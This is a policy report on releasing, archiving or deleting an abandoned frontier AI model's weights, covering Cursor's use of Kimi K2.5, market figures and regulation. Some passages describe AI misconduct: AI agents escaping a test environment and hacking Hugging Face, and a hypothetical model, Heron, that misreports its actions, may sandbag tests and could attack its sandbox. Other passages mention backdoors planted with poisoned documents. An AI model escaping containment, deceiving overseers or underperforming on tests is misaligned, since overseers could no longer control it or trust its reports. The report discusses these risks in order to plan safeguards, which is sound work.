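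In March 2026 Cursor launched its own model, Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had published seven weeks earlier. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company's engineers chose K2.5 after comparing possible base models on their knowledge of programming, their ability to predict Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they ran. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

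Cursor first trained the model further on a large collection of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and the training software rewarded good solutions. An executive said that about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the Kimi base, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. Cursor would therefore have needed about a third more computing to do everything itself, and the skill to train a trillion-weight model from scratch.

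The Decoder gives these scores and prices. CursorBench is Cursor's own test, based on its engineers' work.

| Model | CursorBench score | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | $2.50 | $15.00 |

Cursor did not mention Kimi at the launch. Within hours a developer found the name in the model's internal label, and a co-founder admitted that leaving it out had been a mistake. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that the licence requires large commercial products to display "Kimi K2.5". Moonshot employees publicly questioned whether Cursor had complied with the licence and paid for the model. The dispute ended within a day, when Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and confirmed its commercial agreement through Fireworks,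 a hosting company.

Cursor launched Composer 2.5 on May 18 and again built it on Kimi K2.5, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). By then two open models had overtaken Kimi K2.5, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. This time Cursor's further training accounted for 85% of the computing, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. A company that does most of the training itself can evidently keep using an overtaken base for a while. That is encouraging for abandoned models, although Kimi K2.5 was the leading open model when Cursor launched Composer 2.

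Cursor then prepared to replace Kimi. In June it announced a model with more than 1.5 trillion weights, which it was training from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, according to Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026). SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. Nobody can say how much Kimi contributed to that price, because Cursor already had annual revenue of more than $2 billion when Composer 2 came out. But Kimi's free base model did give Cursor a cheap product of its own until it could afford to train a larger one.

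### OpenRouter's figures and what they miss

In the summer of 2025, open models accounted for 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter and 4% of the revenue. By August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the token requests from the United States, according to a House report that Uren (2026) discusses. The Dong-A Ilbo reports that in the week of October 5, Chinese providers received 48% of all requests, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%.

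Some later figures exaggerate the Chinese lead. Chinese models processed 11.9 times as many tokens as American ones in the last full week of November, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026). That comparison covers only the nine models in OpenRouter's ranking, which processed about 180 trillion of the week's 252 trillion tokens. If American models had processed all the remaining tokens, the ratio would have been 1.9. National shares are also a rough guide to openness, since American companies publish weights too. One such open-weight model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, was in the top ten that week.

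OpenRouter also covers very little of the market, about 1% or less by Nagle and Yue's estimate. Its customers have chosen a service designed for switching between models, so they are probably more willing than most to try an open one. Its records exclude companies that run a model on their own servers or buy directly from a developer or host. Fireworks alone processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. OpenRouter's November total works out to 36 trillion a day.

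Download records cover some of the private use. *The ATOM Report* follows about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. Chinese models had taken the lead only in summer 2025.

The regional shares of new derivatives changed even more. In January 2024, 58% of new derivatives were based on European models, mainly those of the French company Mistral. By February 2026 the European share was 4% and the Chinese share was 70%, nearly all of it from Alibaba's Qwen. Among models with more than 250 billion weights, DeepSeek's were the most popular, with 47% of downloads. Cursor's choice of a trillion-weight base was unusual, as most people who build on open models start from a much smaller one.

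### What switching would save

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers could save by using open models more. For each week of the summer of 2025, they looked for closed models that an open model beat on both price and benchmark score, and calculated what would happen if every customer switched:

**saving = tokens used × (closed price − open price)**

On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67%. The Qwen model cost $0.18 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. A customer that used a billion input tokens a month could have paid $180 instead of $2,000.

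Across all models, switching would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, depending on the benchmark and how customers chose among the better open models. Nagle and Yue applied the middle figure, about 71%, to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion for 2025, which gave a saving of $24.8 billion.

That estimate depends on several doubtful assumptions. It assumes that customers care only about price and benchmark scores, although Nagle and Yue accept that people may have good reasons to stay with their current model, such as switching costs, trust in a brand or reluctance to use a foreign model. It also assumes that the rest of the market resembles OpenRouter and that hosts could serve many new customers without raising prices. Hosts would probably have to raise them, because GPU rents have risen sharply in 2026.

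Most of the $24.8 billion would also be a transfer from closed developers to buyers. Society as a whole would gain only if the open models took fewer resources to run or if lower prices led people to use AI more.

Nagle and Yue's second calculation is more relevant to an abandoned model. They estimated that users of open models would have spent $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year if no open models had existed and they had bought the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. That was the direct value of all open models together. Most single models were worth far less, because their users could have switched to another open one. The estimate leaves out derivatives such as Composer 2, which may be worth more than direct use, and open models have become much more popular since 2025.

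### One release or a series

Suppose customers spend $10 million a month on the cheapest model that does a certain job. Larkfield, the hypothetical bankrupt company, publishes a model that does the same job and costs 20% less to run, and an even cheaper model appears three months later. Larkfield's release saves those customers $10 million × 0.2 × 3 = $6 million. A developer that made a similar improvement every three months would save them at least four times as much over a year, and they could plan on further improvements.

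Customers of hosted models switch quickly. Xiaomi published MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it processed 27% of the tokens handled by OpenRouter's ten leading open models. Meta's share among the top ten fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. Updates, which an abandoned model would not get from its developer, also attract customers. DeepSeek released a new version of V4.1 Flash on October 17, 2026, and six weeks later customers used it for 100 trillion tokens a week, compared with 13.5 trillion for the version it replaced.

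People who fine-tune models stay with older ones longer. Meta's Llama remained the base for about a tenth of new derivatives until early 2026, although Meta published few models in the preceding year. Cursor's second use of Kimi K2.5 fits the same pattern.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows that a model can stay popular without a steady series of successors. *The ATOM Report* compares a model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. By this measure, gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads a week after its release and 20 times as many after six months. MiniMax M2.1, from a Chinese developer that releases models often, fell from 4.2 times as many to 0.8 times in three months. But gpt-oss-120b may have stayed popular because it came from the best-known AI company and can run on a single large GPU.

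An abandoned frontier model might be far larger. At half a byte per weight, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than two servers with eight H100s each can hold. A host would need at least three such servers, at about $1,600 a day in total, and enough customers to keep them busy.

Kimi K3 had customers, but Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because the company had run short of computers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, says that publishing the weights lets Moonshot reach people through other companies' hardware while still selling its own service.

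*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its immediate costs. Developers must therefore be publishing mainly for longer-term gains, which a company in liquidation cannot expect.

The licence may also matter more for an abandoned model. xAI can revoke its licence for Grok 2.5, so a company that built on that model, as Cursor did on Kimi K2.5, could lose the right to its own product. Cursor had a commercial agreement for Kimi K2.5, but a company that wanted better terms for a dissolved developer's model might find nobody with the authority to grant them.

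### The argument about investment

Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded to Kimi K3 by warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so it has an interest in the question, but there is a serious economic argument for concern:

**return = monthly margin × months before an equal open model appears − training cost**

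Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model and earns $200 million a month above its running costs until open models catch up. The developer makes $400 million if that takes seven months, but loses $200 million if it takes four. Investors who expected the loss would pay for less training, and frontier models would improve more slowly. Open models would probably improve more slowly too, since their developers learn a great deal by copying the leaders.

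Cloutier and colleagues describe the same fear, that models will become a commodity and closed developers' margins will collapse. They also find that the time open models take to match each era's first leading model has roughly halved from one era to the next, most recently to about five months.

But the formula assumes that customers leave a closed model as soon as an open one matches its score, and many don't. Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combination of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it. A closed developer has also pulled ahead at the start of each new era, which gives investors a reason to keep paying for research. And people who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome less investment.

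The opposing view is that cheap models spread the benefits of AI and stop a few companies from controlling it. According to the House report, for example, Airbnb said closed models gave it "limited flexibility". James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, expects the competition to push the leading companies to publish better open models.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields on US government bonds rose by about a tenth of a percentage point in the weeks around a typical open-weight release and fell by about as much around a closed one. This suggests that investors may see the two kinds of release differently. Yields often rise when investors expect faster growth, but they move for many other reasons, so this is weak evidence that open models help the economy more.

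Open models have not ended the dominance of a few developers either. One DeepSeek model processed 40% of OpenRouter's tokens in the last full week of November. However, DeepSeek has much less power over its users than a closed developer with the same share would, because users can get the model from dozens of other hosts.

### Revenue in 2026

By August 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, according to Cloutier and colleagues, with nearly all of the growth coming since May 2025. Over the same period, open models went from a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens to well over half of its American traffic. Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was nearly twice Nagle and Yue's estimate for the whole 2025 market, although it includes subscriptions and their estimate did not.

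The Dong-A Ilbo's figures imply that Anthropic received only about 4% of OpenRouter's requests in early October. The most likely explanation is that customers send large amounts of routine work to cheap open models and pay much more to use closed models for difficult tasks, often buying directly from the developer.

So far, open models have not stopped the leading closed developer's revenue from growing, though it might have grown faster without them, and the company could still be losing money after training costs. Prices show some signs of pressure. American companies have introduced cheaper models in response to Chinese ones, and the input price of Anthropic's Opus models fell from $5 per million tokens in March to $4 in October, a small reduction given that a Chinese rival charges 15 cents.

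The same figures give limited support to the view that open models reduce market concentration. Open models have given customers more choice and helped at least one company, Cursor, to compete. But most of the money still seems to go to a few developers of closed models, and Cloutier and colleagues describe OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly that has only begun to face wider competition.

Releasing a single abandoned model would hardly affect investors' decisions. If OpenAI published GPT-6.1 Astra tomorrow, rivals with equally good closed models might lose a few months of high margins, but only once. A rule that every bankrupt developer must publish its weights could have a larger effect, because lenders would know in advance that they could not sell the weights to recover their money. They would probably charge AI companies more for loans, especially companies with few other assets.

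## Policy arguments and the options short of full release

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to publish an abandoned model, and neither forbids it outright. The political debate about open weights in 2026 has mostly concerned Chinese models whose developers still support them, so parts of it need adjusting for abandoned models. Besides publishing or keeping the weights, a developer can delay publication, give selected researchers access, seal the weights in an archive, or delete them.

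### The case for release

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and other companies published an open letter supporting open weights. They argued that startups, universities and public institutions could build on advanced models without training their own, according to the text in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026). On safety, CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* quotes their warning that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas many researchers can examine open weights and find the faults.

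Several signatories would profit from wider use of open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out computers. TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* reports that OpenAI also signed, although IT-Online had listed it among the companies lobbying for restrictions. A company can oppose restrictions on open models without publishing its own best ones.

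In December 2026, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It said that businesses in many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). But in a July letter to a Senate committee, BSA (2026) accepted narrow safeguards for frontier models that threaten national security. The cost argument is weak for an abandoned frontier model, which is usually expensive to run.

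Independence from suppliers is a stronger argument, and events in the summer of 2026 supported it. The US order that took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline was an unpublished letter, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Fable returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, but only approved American institutions could use Mythos. President Macron of France warned that switching models off in this way would damage both American AI companies and the economies that depend on them.

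In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. When Hugging Face's staff asked closed models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* recounts.

The National Law Review says companies must choose between models subject to American control and those subject to Chinese control. An abandoned model under an irrevocable licence would come close to a third option, because no company could withdraw it or change its terms. But downloaded copies of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, already offer most of this independence, so an abandoned model would mainly help people who can't or won't use Chinese models.

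The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds the liberty argument that a variety of open models makes it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. Preservation has fewer advocates in Washington, though historians and medical researchers would benefit from it. Preservation is a good reason to keep an old model's weights, but it justifies publishing them only if no institution can be trusted to store them.

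### The case against release

The main objection to a release is that nobody can reverse it. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and the companies behind the July letter concede that open weights carry distinct risks. A licence does little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

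Another objection concerns accountability. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but would require every developer, open or closed, to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. If the developer has dissolved, no company remains to carry out that duty.

The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that regulators and prosecutors should target harmful conduct instead of code. This approach is better suited to abandoned models because it doesn't depend on the developer's survival. But a prosecutor can act only after the harm, and only against someone the police can find, so the approach would do little to deter a hacker in a country that refuses extradition.

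Users may also be unable to tell whether a model is safe. Republican Sen. Tom Cotton of Arkansas warned that Chinese models may contain backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) and that audits give limited assurance. According to the Manhattan Institute, researchers have planted a backdoor with as few as 250 poisoned documents, though there is no public evidence that China's government has put one in a model. A bankrupt American company could have unknowingly trained a model on poisoned documents, and once its engineers had left, nobody would be able to explain where the data came from.

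The lawyer David Atkinson objects on legal grounds. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that publishing a model doesn't excuse copyright infringement, breach of contract or privacy violations in its training. He was once in-house counsel at Ai2, the developer of the OLMo models, and uses it as his main example. He accepts that open models help science, and proposes a legal safe harbour for research under four conditions:

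- The institution is a nonprofit.
- Its main purpose is scientific research and not product development.
- Its licences forbid commercial use and require anyone who shares a derivative to use the same terms.
- Only verified researchers at nonprofit institutions can get access.

A foundation that bought a bankrupt company's weights could meet the first three conditions, but posting them on a public website would break the fourth. Atkinson's safe harbour therefore supports researcher access to an abandoned model but not its public release.

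His argument is strongest for a model whose developer knowingly trained it on pirated books. It is weaker where courts haven't yet decided whether the training was lawful, as with much of the data developers use. A public release would make any eventual remedy hard to enforce, because a court could order the developer to delete its own copy but could not reach the copies other people had downloaded.

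### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. A company that puts one on the European market must prepare technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Offering the weights as a free download can count as putting the model on the market.

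A developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free and open-source licence may skip the first two requirements, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The European Commission interprets "free" strictly, so a licence that allows only research or excludes large companies does not qualify. xAI's revocable licence for Grok 2.5 would almost certainly not qualify. A licence that met Atkinson's conditions would not qualify either, because it would forbid commercial use.

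The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate for the training of a language model is:

**calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens**

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, floating-point operations. That is nearly four times the threshold of 10²⁵, and the model dates from 2024, so almost any abandoned frontier model would exceed the threshold.

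The developer of such a model must test it against attacks, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises how hard it is to monitor an open-weight model after release, and encourages developers to focus on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

It is unclear who would take over these duties if the developer dissolved. A foundation that published the weights could become responsible for the duties. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a supervised research programme would probably face much lighter requirements.

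### US federal and state rules

No federal law specifically regulates the publication of weights. President Biden introduced reporting requirements for frontier developers by executive order in 2023, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. It did not publish the text, but the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

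The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* defends that exemption. It argues that users alter open models so quickly that a federal test could be out of date within days and give false reassurance. This is a good objection to testing only the original version, but a poor one to a test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, in which researchers altered the model as an attacker would. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes the opposite policy, a mandatory review of every frontier model before public release.

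States have gone further than Congress. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They must publish a transparency report when they make a new model available, including by publishing its weights, but not when they give outsiders access mainly to evaluate it.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. A failing company could drop below that level and face lighter requirements just as it became less able to manage a dangerous model. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the European threshold but falls well short of California's. New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

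The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require frontier developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill's Democratic sponsor is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

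### The House report and the proposals that surround it

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reports that they made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also want AI products to come with a list of components, so that buyers can see which model is inside, and want a national effort to develop American open-weight models.

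The investigators did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or data leak at any of the three companies. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) calls their account of the specific risks "a bit handwavy" and notes that DoorDash already treats all model output as untrusted. Uren considers the proposal for American open-weight models much better.

The Manhattan Institute points out that American companies publish models irregularly, so software developers cannot plan around future releases. Releasing an abandoned American frontier model might look like a cheap way to begin, but it would be another isolated release.

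The Trump administration is considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials hope to discourage this use through publicity rather than a formal restriction.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to remove barriers to American open models and compare them publicly with Chinese ones. Its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), says eligible models must come from US persons, excluding companies controlled by certain foreign adversaries. A model that an American foundation bought from a bankrupt American company would presumably be eligible.

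In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, House members also proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A shutdown order could stop a hosting company from serving an abandoned model, but it could not switch off the copies on people's own computers.

| Proposal | Effect | Status |
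|---|---|---|
| House chairmen's 12 recommendations | Ban Chinese models from federal systems and support American open ones | None enacted |
| Disclosure rule | Make companies reveal their use of Chinese models | Under discussion, with no formal rulemaking announced |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Promote American open models | Passed a House subcommittee on September 1, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Require risk plans, incident reports and independent review | Introduced in July 2026, now being rewritten |
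| "Kill switch" bill | Let the government shut down or restrict risky models | Announced in July 2026 |

Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, so the two Republican chairmen will lose their chairmanships. None of these proposals covers what a developer or trustee should do with an abandoned model.

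### Where export controls can act

Governments have few ways to control weights once they are public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, which are stages that people cannot easily avoid and that a government can supervise.

Governments can restrict a model most easily before publication, when one company holds the weights. The June order to Anthropic treated even a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. After publication, a ban on exporting the weights would be hard to enforce. Just Security points out that developers would have to check who was downloading the model, which would end open access.

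*The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 Biden administration rule that controlled the export of some closed models' weights but excluded weights that anyone could download. A developer could therefore avoid the control by publishing the model's weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Restricting hardware is a more promising way to control who runs a large model, since a company needs at least three servers with eight H100s each to host one the size of Kimi K3. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November 2026 on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Such a rule would affect the use of an abandoned model with trillions of weights, but not of Phi-4, which runs on a single gaming card.

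A government could also require hosting companies to identify customers or block certain requests, which no host did during Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. Such rules would stop only people who rely on a hosted service.

China may also restrict releases. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* describes draft rules for large models that meet thresholds including 10²⁶ training calculations, two trillion weights or a place among the world's ten best. The rules would not restrict access through websites and APIs. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, exceeds the size threshold, but GLM-5.2 does not. The public consultation ran until November 15, 2026. If the final rules stopped Chinese companies from publishing their largest models, the open lag would probably grow and an abandoned American model would keep its lead for longer.

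### Five options for an abandoned model

The options differ most in what a developer can still change after choosing one.

| Option | Who pays | Who is responsible | What people gain | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | Publisher for testing, users for computers | Publisher for the release, users for what they do | Everyday use, derivatives and research | Nothing |
| Release after a fixed delay | Developer or foundation for storage and a second test | Whoever holds the weights until publication | Research and preservation, with less everyday use | Everything until publication |
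| Researcher access | Developer, foundation or government | Institution that runs the programme | Safety research and repeated experiments | Future access, but not copies that researchers have taken away |
| Sealed archive | Archive or its donors | Archive | A chance to study or publish the model later | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Deletion | Developer, at almost no cost | Developer, for erasing every copy | No further risk of theft or misuse | Nothing |

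Only immediate release gives ordinary users a frontier model while it may still be ahead of other models. The publisher should be confident in its tests before release, because it could not undo a mistake discovered a week later.

A fixed delay gives other open models time to catch up, and a public date makes it harder for a developer to let a vague promise lapse, as xAI seems to have done with Grok 3. But a date alone could force a developer to publish a model that is still unusually dangerous. The Manhattan Institute proposes that companies publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, the companies could cooperate on security without the threat of antitrust lawsuits. A solvent frontier developer might accept these terms, but a company in liquidation does not need antitrust protection.

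Approved researchers can be allowed to download the weights if they promise to protect them. Özcan and colleagues compare this to dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which give approved scientists access to sensitive genetic and medical data. Alternatively, the weights can stay in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers where researchers run experiments without downloading them.

Özcan and colleagues expect developers who value openness to help pay for these systems. An older report on open weights by NTIA, a US agency that advises on communications policy, also recommended that the federal government enable independent research on some closed models. Government money would be especially useful after a bankruptcy, when no developer is left to pay.

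An archive costs far less than a sandbox. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, storing a copy of Grok 2.5 would cost about $130 a year. Renting eight H100s to run it for 100 days a year would cost about $53,000, excluding staff. A dangerous model would need better security than ordinary cloud storage provides, but a small foundation could probably still afford to archive it.

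The archive would need clear rules on who can open it, for what purpose and when. Without them, a future director could publish the weights carelessly, or refuse every request and make the archive useless.

Deletion is sometimes the right choice. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data, as it did with the photo app company Everalbum in 2021. Deletion may also be best when a model is dangerous and nobody will pay to secure it. However, the weights may be evidence in a copyright case, so a developer facing a lawsuit should not delete them without legal advice. Deletion also prevents researchers from learning from the model's failure.

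### Anthropic's promise and what an insolvency would do to it

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to publish them. Its reasons for preserving them included users who value particular models, research on older models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

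Anthropic's promise would not clearly cover a model that the company trained and shelved without significant internal use. It also lasts only for the lifetime of the company, so it would end if Anthropic were liquidated.

If Anthropic reorganised under chapter 11, it would continue to exist and could easily afford the storage. But the promise is a public statement and not obviously a contract, so a user or researcher would probably struggle to enforce it. A company that bought the weights in a bankruptcy sale would have to keep the promise only if the sale agreement required it. In chapter 7, a trustee could sell the weights or stop paying to store them.

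Escrow would be more durable. A developer deposits a file with an independent agent, and a contract states when the agent must hand it over and to whom. Software customers already use this arrangement to protect themselves in case a supplier fails. An AI developer could name a university or foundation as the recipient.

Bankruptcy courts often refuse to enforce a contract clause that takes effect merely because a company has filed for bankruptcy. A safer plan is to give the foundation a licence while the developer is solvent and let it collect the weights when, for example, nobody has offered the model for a year. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the holder of an intellectual property licence keep certain rights even if the bankrupt company drops the contract. This would help only if a court accepted that the weights are intellectual property.

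A developer that waits until it is nearly bankrupt to give away its weights might only create a lawsuit. Under section 548, a trustee can generally reverse a transfer from the previous two years if the company was insolvent and received much less than the property was worth.

### A shelved model that can hack and deceive

Suppose a solvent company completes a model called Heron and shelves it. Heron builds complete attacks in 25% of attempts on a hacking test, compared with 12% for the best open-weight model. It also misreports its own actions in 6% of long tasks. Özcan and colleagues' tiers range from open publication, through verified downloads and sandboxes, to a tier for models that may be unsafe to open at all.

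Heron fails the conditions for open publication because it would give criminals a tool about twice as successful as any they could download. The difference might be larger, since a model that misreports its actions may also hold back during a test. Evaluators should therefore treat its 25% score as a minimum. They could fine-tune Heron on hacking tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to see whether the score rises.

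Verified downloads look safer, but each copy is another opportunity for theft. If 40 universities had a copy and each had a 1% chance of losing it in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be:

**1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%**

The 1% figure is invented, and real risks would vary between universities. But a single theft would be enough to make Heron available to everyone, so verified downloads are also a poor choice.

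A sandbox is better, provided it is built for this model. Heron is good at breaking into computers, so it might attack the sandbox. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment before they broke into Hugging Face. The computers running Heron should have no internet connection, and staff should keep activity logs on separate machines it cannot reach. Because Heron sometimes gives deceptive accounts of its actions, researchers should check what it did from those logs and never from its own reports.

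Before admitting anyone, the company could prepare a safety case, a method that AISI uses. The company would state a specific claim, such as "no researcher can remove the weights", and set out the evidence and reasoning for it. An outside body should review the case, because the company has an interest in approving its own work.

The company could revisit the decision later. AISI estimates that open models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months in hacking. If Heron was two months ahead of the frontier in hacking when the company completed it, open models should catch up with it 6 to 9 months after completion. The company could then test Heron again. If open models had matched it in every dangerous field, publishing it would add little to what criminals could do.

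The deception would still be a problem for anyone who let Heron work unsupervised. The company could warn users, but people who made derivatives might leave the warning out. Few people would need Heron for ordinary work, because better models would be available by then. So the company could reasonably keep it in the sandbox for research instead of publishing it.

If the company went bankrupt before then, a government institute could take over the sandbox. If no institute would, an archive with strong security could keep the weights until someone could afford to study them. Deleting Heron would be better than leaving it on a rented server that former employees still had the password to.
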